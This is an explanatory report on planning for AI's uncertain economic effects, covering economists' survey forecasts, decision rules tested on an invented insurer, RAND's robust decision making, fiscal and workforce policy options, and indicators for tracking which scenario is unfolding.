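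A close match for growth is also fairly easy to get, because any set of weights would give a figure between 2.0 and 3.3 percent. When an expert's unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their conditional ones, Karger and colleagues also asked the expert to review it, and dropped it if the expert left it unchanged. This removed only 3 of the 69 economists from the first row, so it probably had little effect on the result.

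The conditional forecasts are so close together that the probabilities have little influence on expected growth. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise expected GDP in 2030 by about 0.7 percent, compared with about 3 percent for the same shift from Anthropic's modest scenario to its extreme one. A ministry that finds Anthropic's figures believable therefore has more reason to argue about probabilities.

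### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some economists expect much more growth than others. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that such disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will progress, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. For growth in 2025 to 2029, they proceeded as follows:

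1. Each economist had given a low, middle and high forecast, once unconditionally and once for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three.
2. From these two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They treated slow and moderate as one scenario.
3. They pooled the economists' curves. The pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points, which gives a variance of 1.49², or about 2.23.
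4. They split this variance into two parts: total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance of the scenarios' averages.
5. They split each part again, into individual economists' own uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

The median forecasts allow a rough check of the fourth step. Rapid progress has a 14 percent chance and brings growth of 3.3 percent. The merged scenario has an 86 percent chance and brings about 2.33 percent, which is 0.97 points less. The variance of the two averages is

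0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² ≈ 0.113

or about 5.1 percent of 2.23. The paper's full results are below.

| Share of variance in growth forecasts, 2025–2029 | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

People often quote the between-scenario share as 5.2 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, for instance, repeats that figure from the researchers' Twitter thread. The paper gives 5.1 percent for 2030 and 5.3 percent for 2050. The 5.2 probably comes from adding the rounded figures 4.9 and 0.3.

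The thread also attributes the whole 5.2 percent to disagreement about AI capabilities, which is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will occur. Disagreement over the scenarios' probabilities accounts for only 0.3 percent, because it hardly changes the growth forecasts. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. With the averages above, raising that probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds 0.13 points to expected growth.

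The method can attribute most of the variance to differences between scenarios. In an invented example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6 or 8 percent under rapid progress and 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise, and 89 percent of the variance there lies between scenarios.

### Sets built on the pace of AI progress

These results are discouraging for scenario sets that vary only the pace of AI progress, like the OECD's four trajectories. If a ministry assigned each trajectory one growth figure, it would miss most of the range that economists consider plausible. Learning that progress would not be rapid would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.49 to 1.36 points, and learning that it would be rapid would increase it to 1.98. The ministry should therefore develop several economic outcomes for each level of capability, and probably the most for rapid progress.

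But the 5 percent figure somewhat understates how much the pace of progress matters. Treating slow and moderate progress as separate scenarios in the rough calculation raises the share to about 8.5 percent. The calculation also reveals little about extremes. Under rapid progress, the economists' pooled forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45 percent in 2050. A ministry that depends on wage taxes would want to prepare for that, even if it adds little to the variance of GDP growth.

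Some of the other 95 percent reflects uncertainty about things besides AI. Economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change, ageing and falling immigration, which could affect growth at any level of AI progress. This weakens the paper's conclusion that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, since some of them may instead disagree about the American economy. But the middle half of their growth forecasts covered a wider range under rapid progress (2.9 to 4.5 percent) than under slow progress (1.5 to 2.2 percent), so AI does seem to add to the disagreement.

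### How respondents may have read the rapid scenario

Growth of 3.5 percent seems low for a world in which AI can run companies and robots can do any factory job. Slow adoption is one explanation. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Many economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

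Some respondents may also have pictured weaker AI than the scenario describes. They had to judge which scenario would be the best overall match, so a world with highly capable software but clumsy robots could count as rapid. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines AI that is far more capable. If their growth forecasts differ for that reason, the calculation counts a disagreement about capability as one about economics. The researchers acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent. That is only partly reassuring, since respondents may not have written down how capable the AI they imagined was.

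The dates are also a problem, because they would bring the conditional forecasts closer together. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so rapid progress could arrive after that period ended. The scenarios also don't specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050, so a world with slow progress to 2030 might have caught up by the 2050 forecast. A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, which avoids tying the answer to 2030.

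The probabilities are also complicated to interpret. For each scenario, respondents estimated the chance that more members of an expert panel would choose it than any other at the end of 2030. In an earlier survey by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), respondents had instead estimated the share of panelists who would choose each scenario, and the institute reported these shares as probabilities. These are different quantities. If everyone expected 23 percent of a panel to choose "rapid" and most of the rest to choose "moderate", the chance of "rapid" winning would be close to zero. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, and the institute changed its wording.

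The newer question avoids that mistake, but its instructions showed respondents the averages from an earlier survey (30 percent for slow, 48 percent for moderate and 22 percent for rapid), which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data in the survey, which would pull forecasts towards past growth rates.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to the answers of experienced and North American economists. They describe the effect as minimal, but the weighting lowered two of the headline forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, growth from 4.0 to 3.5 percent and participation from 58 to 55 percent.

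The probabilities assigned to the scenarios are probably out of date. The 12-hour task length that METR measured in February 2026, as the survey closed, already exceeds what the slow scenario describes for software in 2030. In a LEAP survey that month, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. Karger and colleagues think the later date may explain part of the difference, though the two samples also differed. The conditional forecasts changed much less. Forecast growth under rapid progress was 3.0 percent for 2025 to 2029, compared with 3.3 percent in the main survey, and forecast participation in 2050 was again 55 percent. A ministry that followed the median economist would now go ahead with its £1 billion reform, even though economists' forecasts of the effects of rapid progress had hardly changed.

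## Testing strategies across scenarios

Planners have to choose a strategy whether or not they assign probabilities to the scenarios. They list their options and estimate how each would turn out in every scenario. They then revise each option to improve its results in the scenarios where it does badly, and test the revised version. The list should include carrying on as before, because that also has a result in every scenario.

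Officials can do much of this testing through discussion. The Government Office for Science keeps its scenarios deliberately broad and suggests that each policy team ask what each scenario would mean for its own area. But officials can use figures to find conflicts between options that are easy to miss in discussion.

### A firm's choice in three scenarios

The figures in this example are invented. An insurance company with 1,000 claims handlers has to decide how much to spend on AI that processes claims. It can wait, invest in stages (starting with simple claims and extending the system if that works), or rebuild the whole department around AI at once. Its planners borrow the names of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios and estimate how much each option would add to profits by 2030 in each scenario, in £ million.

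| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −20 | −60 |
| Staged investment | −5 | 15 | 30 |
| Full investment | −30 | 20 | 80 |

Waiting costs nothing if AI hardly changes insurance, but in the other two scenarios rivals with cheaper claims handling take the company's customers. Full investment loses money in the modest scenario because the system can't do enough of the work to pay for itself. Staged investment isn't the best option in any scenario.

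A cautious board might compare the worst result of each option: −60 for waiting, −5 for staged investment and −30 for full investment. It would then choose staged investment.

Another board might want to avoid looking back on a bad choice. Regret measures this:

regret = best result available in the scenario − result of the option chosen

| Regret | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
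| Wait | 0 | 40 | 140 | 140 |
| Staged investment | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Full investment | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Full investment has the smallest maximum regret, so this board would rebuild the department at once.

A third board might give the scenarios weights of 40, 45 and 15 percent and compare averages:

staged: 0.40 × (−5) + 0.45 × 15 + 0.15 × 30 = 9.25

full: 0.40 × (−30) + 0.45 × 20 + 0.15 × 80 = 9.0

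Staged investment comes out ahead by £0.25 million. If the board moved one percentage point of weight from the modest scenario to the extreme one, the averages would become 9.6 and 10.1, and full investment would come out ahead. Nobody can estimate such weights to within a point, so the board can't choose between the two options by comparing their averages.

The other two rules disagree because they treat missed profits differently. Regret counts £50 million of missed profit the same as a £50 million loss. That would be a mistake for a company that could not survive losing £30 million, though it might suit one with plenty of cash.

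Regret also depends heavily on which scenarios and options the table includes. If the board dismissed the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, as some economists did, the largest regrets would be 40, 5 and 30, and staged investment would be the clear choice. Adding an option can also shift the choice to staged investment. Suppose the board could expand with more staff and no AI, which would yield 30, −40 and −100. No sensible board would choose this, but it raises the best result in the modest scenario from 0 to 30. The largest regret from full investment then rises to 60, while that from staged investment stays at 50, so the rule now favours staged investment.

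The table is therefore more useful for improving the options than for choosing between them. Staged investment falls furthest behind the alternatives in the extreme scenario. Suppose this is because every insurer wants to expand at the same time and the suppliers have no capacity left. For £2 million, the company could reserve the right to expand quickly, which would be worth £30 million in the extreme scenario. The results for staged investment would then be −7, 13 and 58. Its largest regret would fall to 22 and its weighted average would rise to 11.75, so it would beat full investment under all three rules. Full investment would regain the higher average only if the extreme scenario's weight rose from 15 percent to more than about 21 percent, with the increase taken from the modest scenario's weight.

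### Robust decision making

Robust decision making extends the testing of strategies from a few scenarios to thousands of futures. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at RAND, began the work that led to it in the early 1990s. They were looking for actions that would perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever the future turned out to be. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes using computers to make better decisions without making better predictions.

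Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set out four steps:

1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find the conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from the rest. This is called scenario discovery.
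4. They compare the plan with alternatives that might fail less often and consider what those would cost.

The group then revises the plan and repeats the steps until it is satisfied.

In 2007 RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan in 200 possible futures. The plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. This happened in about 120 of the 200 futures.

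The analysts varied six factors, but only a combination of three led to high costs. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If even one of these did not happen, the plan generally avoided high costs.

Scenario discovery tests a plan first and then builds scenarios from the conditions in which it fails, whereas planners normally write the scenarios first. Lempert (2020) argues that scenarios chosen by experts can be biased or have little to do with the decision, and that it is better to derive them from the analysis. The water agency found its scenario, a drier climate with less water from every source, by examining where its plan failed.

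Such a description is rarely perfect, and analysts judge it by its coverage and density. Suppose, with invented figures, that the finance ministry tests a tax plan in 1,000 futures and misses its revenue target in 200. A program finds that 150 of the 1,000 futures combine high automation with scarce capital, and that the plan fails in 120 of those 150. The description's coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, which is 120 ÷ 200, or 60 percent. Its density is the share of the futures it describes in which the plan fails, which is 120 ÷ 150, or 80 percent. A narrower description would usually have higher density but lower coverage, so the ministry would have to decide which matters more.

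Robust decision making would help the finance ministry mainly by finding dangerous combinations of assumptions that lie between the named scenarios. One example is Korinek and colleagues' mixed case, in which moderately capable AI lowered total wages by about 7 percent. The method would search for such cases systematically and show how far each assumption has to move before revenue falls short.

The method can also show people what they would have to believe to prefer one option to another. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Lempert and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the cost to taxpayers depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards.

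The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, it would have saved money. Congress renewed the guarantee, and RAND says the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. But this account comes from the method's developers, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee without the analysis.

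### Limits and costs

The choice of futures can introduce probabilities into robust decision making, which is often said to avoid them. If the water analysts had made more of their 200 futures dry, the plan would have failed in more than 120 of them, so the count is not a probability of failure. Comparing plans across the same futures is safer, but the result can still depend on the mix of futures.

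A more serious limitation is that every run uses the same model. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out shortages of demand, so the finance ministry would never see one, however many times it ran the model. Participants in a workshop that only writes stories can at least include such a shortage, even if they can't estimate its size.

Running the model takes relatively little time. Ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, which would take a little over a day at one second each. Most of the time and money goes into building a model that people trust and agreeing on the ranges to test. In *Planning for multiple futures at once*, Hintermann recalls a scenario exercise in which credible models took months of expert work and needed talent that few organisations could afford. The insurer probably doesn't need such a model for a £30 million decision, though a ministry redesigning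 its tax system might.

### Applications to AI's economic effects

Researchers have applied the method to AI's economic effects, though not yet widely. *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2025), tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The simulations varied how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. Sytsma scored each package on growth, inequality, regret and the share of futures in which it achieved a chosen goal.

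The study distinguishes two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation takes over work that people do now, as when a bank first uses AI to approve mortgages. Vertical automation improves something machines already do, such as the bank's fraud detection. All the best policy packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation to keep growth at its historical rate while limiting inequality.

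This result is more specific than those of most scenario exercises, but a finance ministry would struggle to use it. Sytsma calls for better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in firms and industries, which a tax office would need before it could subsidise one and restrain the other. With generative AI, the distinction may also be hard to maintain, because a better language model improves the fraud software and makes the mortgage staff easier to replace. A subsidy for one kind of automation could therefore speed up the other. The finding is robust across the economic model's assumptions, but another economic model might not reproduce it.

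In a second study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared autonomous AI agents with AI that assists people. Forgoing the agents until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. This range measures regret for a whole economy and reflects different attitudes to risk, so people who agree on the simulations could still disagree about the cost of caution.

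### Stages, hedges and triggers

Planners have three common ways to make a strategy more robust. They can invest in stages, which limits the loss if the first stage fails. They can buy a hedge, something that pays off when the main plan does badly. Or they can make a commitment that takes effect only if a particular event occurs.

A simplified case shows when staging is worthwhile. Suppose AI turns out to be either very useful to the insurer, with probability p, or not useful enough. Investing fully and being wrong loses L. A trial costs c, and a company that runs one before expanding loses a further amount D to the delay if AI proves useful. Running a trial first is better if

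(1 − p) × L > p × D + c

The left side is the expected loss that the trial avoids, and the right side is what it costs. In the insurer's original table, using only the modest and extreme scenarios, L is 30, c is 5 and D is 45. The trial is then better if the probability of the extreme scenario is less than one in three.

The formula assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which is doubtful with AI. A trial in 2027 tests the models of 2027, and a failure may be weak evidence about those of 2029. Delay could also do more harm than it appears to. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly half of the gain in GDP by 2030 arrives in the last twelve months, so a company that needs a year to expand after a successful trial could miss much of it. The insurer should probably repeat its trial with new models and start preparing to expand before the results are in.

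Triggered commitments made the biggest difference in the water study. RAND compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. Making the 2005 plan adaptive cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30, without changing the agency's initial actions. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water for dry years, which reduced the number to 25.

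Most of the improvement therefore came from a promise to act later. The simulated agency always keeps that promise, but a real one might not after an election or a budget cut. Checking every five years would also be far too slow for AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND researchers produced largely with language models, suggests timing each action according to the relevant evidence. Under this approach, governments should adjust safety measures as AI becomes more capable, but can wait to adjust workforce policy until they observe effects such as job losses. Waiting seems reasonable for setting the size of a retraining budget, but less reasonable for anything that takes years to build, such as a new system for paying benefits.

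### Corporate workforce planning

The World Economic Forum gives companies different advice for each of its four futures. The table's last column applies that advice to the invented insurer.

| Future | Advice from the World Economic Forum | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Redesign the business around AI agents and the people who complement them | Train claims handlers to supervise agents |
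| The Age of Displacement | Keep people in control of critical processes and avoid dependence on one AI provider | Retain experienced handlers and a second supplier |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Redesign tasks for people and AI together; expand training and internal moves | Retrain most handlers and cut few jobs |
| Stalled Progress | Build financial buffers and train people for specific jobs | Sign short AI contracts and keep hiring |

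It also lists nine "no-regret" moves for any future. It advises companies to start with small, low-risk experiments and expand the ones that work, plan technology and staffing together, invest in collaboration between people and AI, improve their data, and anticipate which skills they will need. The other four moves concern trust, differences between occupations, mixed-age teams, and partnerships.

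Most of these strategies would involve some regret, as defined above. In "The Age of Displacement", automation becomes much cheaper than retraining, and by 2030 there are few opportunities left for people to complement AI. An insurer that had spent heavily on collaboration between its handlers and AI would regret at least some of that spending. The World Economic Forum also wants older workers to learn about AI from younger ones, which will be difficult for companies that have stopped hiring young people.

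The moves are more useful as a starting point for a staged plan. The insurer could try AI on its simplest claims and leave some vacancies unfilled, but still hire a few graduates each year so that it has experienced handlers later. As a hedge, it could keep enough staff to process claims without AI if the system fails or the supplier raises its prices. It could also decide now to extend AI to injury claims only after the system has made fewer errors than its staff for two consecutive quarters.

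A company can shrink gradually by leaving vacancies open. People in American cognitive occupations quit at a rate of 0.63 percent a month, so a company that hired nobody would lose about a fifth of its staff in three years and 40 percent in nearly seven. The payments company Block cut 40 percent of its staff at once in February 2026, and its share price rose 20 percent, according to O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*. Investors evidently approved, but a cut that large is a full investment, and it will be expensive to reverse if AI can't do the work. The insurer could reduce its staff gradually and plan for larger cuts, with redundancy pay and retraining already budgeted, if AI passes its tests much sooner than expected.

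### Tax and social insurance

Governments face a similar choice, but they may have less money to work with. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF workshop expected the wage-tax base to shrink and social spending to rise, especially if AI spreads fast. Higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move abroad. The shortfall would be worst in countries that mainly import AI services.

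The workshop's fiscal proposals don't come with a timetable, but its two scenarios suggest one.

| Proposal | If AI spreads slowly | If AI spreads fast | Possible first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax individuals' capital income and unusually high profits more effectively | Helps a little | Needed, but can't replace all the wage tax | Close loopholes and improve enforcement now |
| Make benefits depend less on having had a job, and able to expand quickly | Rarely needed in full | Essential | Build the payment system now |
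| Help people change jobs, with retraining and wage insurance | The main response | Less effective as fewer jobs remain | Start small and measure results |
| Pay a broad or universal basic income | Probably unnecessary | Possibly needed in extreme cases | Work out the cost and funding |

The workshop advised against blunt "robot taxes" in either scenario. Such a tax would presumably also fall on machines that make workers more productive.

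Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, so it can only help in scenarios where there are jobs to take. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites an estimate that an American scheme raised participants' probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent. Evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging, according to Anthropic's economic policy framework (June 2026).

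Subsidies that keep people in their existing jobs carry a greater risk. Germany's short-time work scheme helped it avoid a rise in unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis, when the lost work was likely to return. If AI has permanently removed the work, the same scheme would delay people's move to something else. Anthropic acknowledges that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to employment. These measures are not robust across scenarios, so a government that uses them should set an end date.

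The finance ministry could also consider holding shares in foreign AI companies as a hedge. The shares would tend to rise in futures like "Transformation Economy", where wages fall and the profits go overseas. They would fall if AI disappointed, but then the ministry would probably still have most of its wage tax revenue. The hedge would fail if cheap open models replaced workers without making the leading developers rich, or if share prices already included the expected profits. Buying the shares would also be controversial. At a July 2026 workshop described in Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, some participants in the American discussions opposed government stakes in leading AI companies.

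Anthropic groups its policies by the unemployment rate that would trigger them. At around 5 percent unemployment, the US government would prepare, for example by giving people investment accounts that need years to grow. At around 10 percent, it would expand income support, with longer unemployment benefits starting automatically in every state. This grouping is useful because it separates policies that have to start early from those that can wait.

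Unemployment is a risky main trigger, though, because pay may fall instead of employment. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, unemployment stays near 3 percent while office workers' pay collapses, so the second stage would never begin. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share, but gives no thresholds for them.

Unemployment insurance is a good test of whether a familiar policy is robust. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers it to new programmes because it is flexible and automatic and already exists in all 50 states. This is a strong practical argument, since nobody yet knows who will lose work. But Equitable Growth, an American think tank, points out that most of these benefits exclude people entering or returning to the labour market. The payroll data suggest that people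 in their early twenties are among the first affected, and many may not have worked long enough to qualify.

The policy therefore fails for the group that may need it first, and governments can fix that by changing who qualifies. Congress did something similar in 2020, when it temporarily covered self-employed and gig workers. During the pandemic, many states' computer systems could not handle the number of claims and took months to deliver emergency extensions. Replacing those systems would be useful in any severe recession, with or without AI. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* says very little is known about whether social insurance is equipped for AI.

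### When advice is too general to guide spending

Advice that works in every scenario often works because it is vague. Recommending better data, more trust or a benefits system that can expand rules nothing out, because hardly anyone would argue against these things. A company with £10 million to spend needs to know how to split it between data and training, and most lists of no-regret moves don't help with that.

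Sources also disagree about how much the right policies overlap across scenarios. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, change them gradually or create new ones. Fathom's *The Future of Work* stresses that plausible futures demand very different responses. Both can be right, because the early steps (better data, a working payment system) are cheap and similar across scenarios, while the later ones are expensive and differ a lot. A government could therefore take only the cheap steps and wrongly consider itself prepared.

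At its July workshop, the non-profit Partnership on AI asked 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations for actions that would work in both a slow and a fast future. Support grew for measures including taxing wealth generated by AI, reforming unemployment insurance and expanding training. But participants could not agree on how to tax the wealth, and those in the global discussions tended to think that training suited mainly the slow future. Many worried that the proposals were too small for the fast one. Looking for measures that suit both futures may favour small ones, because a measure large enough for mass unemployment looks wasteful if unemployment stays low.

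Triggers can reduce this conflict, since a large programme costs little until it starts. Some participants proposed them, but others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis. That objection is fair, and it is a reason to write both the trigger and the funding into law, so that a future government would have to act to stop the programme.

To be specific, advice should state an amount, a date, a source of funding, a condition for stopping or expanding, and the scenario in which the money would be wasted. "Strengthen safety nets" includes none of these. In an invented example, the finance ministry might instead extend unemployment benefits from six months to twelve if total pay in office jobs stays 3 percent below its previous trend for two quarters. The extension would cost up to £4 billion a year, funded by a higher tax on capital gains, and would end when pay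 recovered or after three years. Officials could test this rule in each scenario. They might find that it never takes effect in the modest scenario, works well in the substantial one and reaches the spending limit within months in the extreme one. They could then decide whether to raise the limit or prepare a second measure.

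## Tracking and revising scenarios as AI changes

The finance ministry's benefit rule starts extra payments when office pay stays 3 percent below trend for two quarters. It works only if someone measures office pay quickly enough for the money to help. Planners also need timely measurements of their signposts, the indicators they choose in advance to show which scenario events are moving towards.

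### What makes a good signpost

A signpost has to take clearly different values in different scenarios. Annual GDP growth does this well in the model that Korinek and colleagues built at Anthropic, where it reaches 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent by 2030. But a ministry that waited until 2030 to see the figure could no longer prepare for it. The signal also has to come early enough:

date of the signal + time needed to act ≤ date the policy is needed

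If a new benefits system takes two years to build and the country might need it by the start of 2030, the ministry needs to know by the start of 2028 whether to build it. An annual survey would provide only one or two more readings before then, while a monthly survey would provide about a dozen.

Each signpost needs an action, such as ordering the payment system if unemployment among office workers passes 4 percent. Otherwise officials will probably keep waiting for the next reading. The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure. It lets them choose the measures, which makes sense because a health department and a finance ministry need different warnings.

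### Candidate indicators for AI

The table compares six candidates. The 2030 values come from Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

| Indicator | Starting point | Value in 2030 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Software tasks of 12 hours in February 2026 | Not in the model | Good results in software may not carry over to other work |
| Adoption, as a share of the work in affected tasks | 10% | 20%, 40%, 60% | Surveys usually count firms, not work |
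| Productivity gain per task | 35% to 57% | 35%, 57%, 123% | Trials are slow and often test old models |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | About 50% in chat, 75% in business software | 50%, 75%, 90% | The answer depends on the product |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a new kind of job | 3 months | 3, 6, 13 months | AI has displaced too few people to measure it |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4%, 56.1%, 45.2% | It changes late |

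Capability tests give the earliest warning, because AI has to be able to do a task before firms can use it for that. Researchers can also run them on every new model. But AI can score highly whether firms adopt it quickly or hardly use it, so the ministry needs other signposts for adoption. A test also stops being useful once AI gets nearly everything right.

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring what the ministry wants to know, though their figures depend heavily on how they define use. In the US Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues used for their starting value, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, and 23 percent of firms had workers who used generative AI for their own tasks. The ministry would do better to track changes in one of these figures than to argue about which level is right.

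The UK scenarios give rough markers for firms' AI use in 2030. In "Slow Burn", only a small proportion of firms have successfully integrated AI, compared with a sizeable minority in "Open Frontier". Around half use it in "Augmented Growth", and most do in the other two scenarios. About one in four UK firms already used AI in 2026, but the ministry would have to define integration before it could judge that figure against the markers.

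The gain per task and the share of work that AI does alone could help distinguish Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, because their values already differ across the scenarios in 2026, but the evidence is too imprecise to choose one. All three starting values for the gain per task lie within the range that field trials and leading firms suggest. About half of conversations on Claude's chat site look like automation, which matches the modest scenario. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share is about three quarters, which matches the substantial scenario. The ministry could track whether work moves from the chat site to businesses' own software, although one company's customers may not be typical.

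Official statistics already track how quickly unemployed people find jobs. Between 2010 and 2019, about 22 percent of unemployed Americans found one each month. An ordinary recession would lower that figure too, so the ministry should compare the rate for office workers with the rate for everyone else.

### Why current data can't separate the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same mid-2026 estimates of tasks affected and adoption. Both then follow S-shaped curves, on which

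ln(value ÷ (ceiling − value))

rises by the same amount each year. In the substantial scenario, adoption goes from 0.10 to 0.40 in three and a half years and has a ceiling of 1. The expression rises from ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = −2.20 to ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = −0.41, or by about 0.51 a year. The same calculation for tasks affected, with a ceiling of 0.624, gives the other curve. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work done with AI at dates in between.

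| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

At the start of 2027, the extreme and modest scenarios differ by only one percentage point of the economy's work. Surveys are unlikely to detect that difference, since their estimates of AI use range from 18 to 32 percent depending on how they define it. Korinek and colleagues therefore say that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios yet, though they think this may become clearer within a year or two.

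By the start of 2028, when the ministry has to decide about its benefits system, the extreme scenario should be fairly easy to recognise. On a rough calculation, the labour share would have fallen by 4 percentage points in that scenario, compared with 1.3 in the substantial scenario and 0.3 in the modest one. The substantial and modest scenarios would still be hard to tell apart, because an ordinary recession or a revision to the statistics could hide a difference of one point. The calculation also uses smooth curves, but real adoption could stall for a year and then jump.

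The UK set has the same problem, because rapid AI progress throughout 2027 would be compatible with all five scenarios. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows only after 2028. In "Transformation Economy", AI becomes able to do most remote work from 2029, and in "Take-Off" it overtakes experts in the same year. A department would therefore be wrong to drop "Slow Burn" because of rapid progress in 2027.

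The ministry may not get a clear signal before it has to act, so it would be safer to design the benefits system now, at fairly low cost, and use the 2028 readings to decide how much of it to build.

### How much one reading should change

A ministry that gives its scenarios weights can use Bayes' rule to update them:

new weight = old weight × chance of the reading in that scenario ÷ total for all scenarios

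Suppose a survey finds that firms' use of AI rose by 3 percentage points in a quarter. A rise of that size is slightly more likely in the faster scenarios but could easily happen in any of them. All the figures below are invented.

| | Old weight | Chance of the reading | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 40% | 30% | 0.120 | 35.1% |
| Substantial | 45% | 36% | 0.162 | 47.4% |
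| Extreme | 15% | 40% | 0.060 | 17.5% |

The extreme scenario gains only 2.5 points from the survey. A newspaper might report the survey as proof that AI is taking over the economy. A ministry that reacted that way would have to reverse itself after the next weak quarter.

Ten such readings would raise the probability of the extreme scenario to 46 percent only if they were independent. If a popular new product raised AI use in all ten surveys, the ministry would have only one piece of evidence.

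The scenario weights should change much more when a reading is far more likely in one scenario than in the others. For example, the ministry might estimate that unemployment among office workers has a 2 percent chance of passing 5 percent by the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, a 5 percent chance in the substantial one and a 40 percent chance in the extreme one. If unemployment did pass 5 percent by then, the extreme scenario's weight would rise from 15 to 66 percent.

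Bayes' rule only compares the scenarios that the ministry already has. If a reading had a 1 percent chance in each of them, the weights would not change, even though the reading would be a strong hint that something is wrong with the whole set. The ministry should also look at the total of the products. The total in the table, 0.342, is not unusual. A total of 0.01 would be a reason to write new scenarios instead of adjusting the weights on the old ones.

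### How the UK scenarios aged

GO-Science prepared its first set of UK scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that some aspects "may also soon become dated". The set was about 17 months old when the public first saw it in April 2025, and a new set replaced it 14 months later.

The original narratives included turning points for 2025 that readers can now check. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems that need less computing power. Nearly the opposite happened, as the largest technology companies more than doubled their investment between 2023 and 2025 and general-purpose chatbots developed into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks.

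The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario did better. In it, cheap, capable AI services from authoritarian states start selling worldwide in 2025. DeepSeek's low-cost model appeared in January of that year, three months before the scenario did. A department could have used these turning points as signposts because they were specific, had dates and differed between scenarios.

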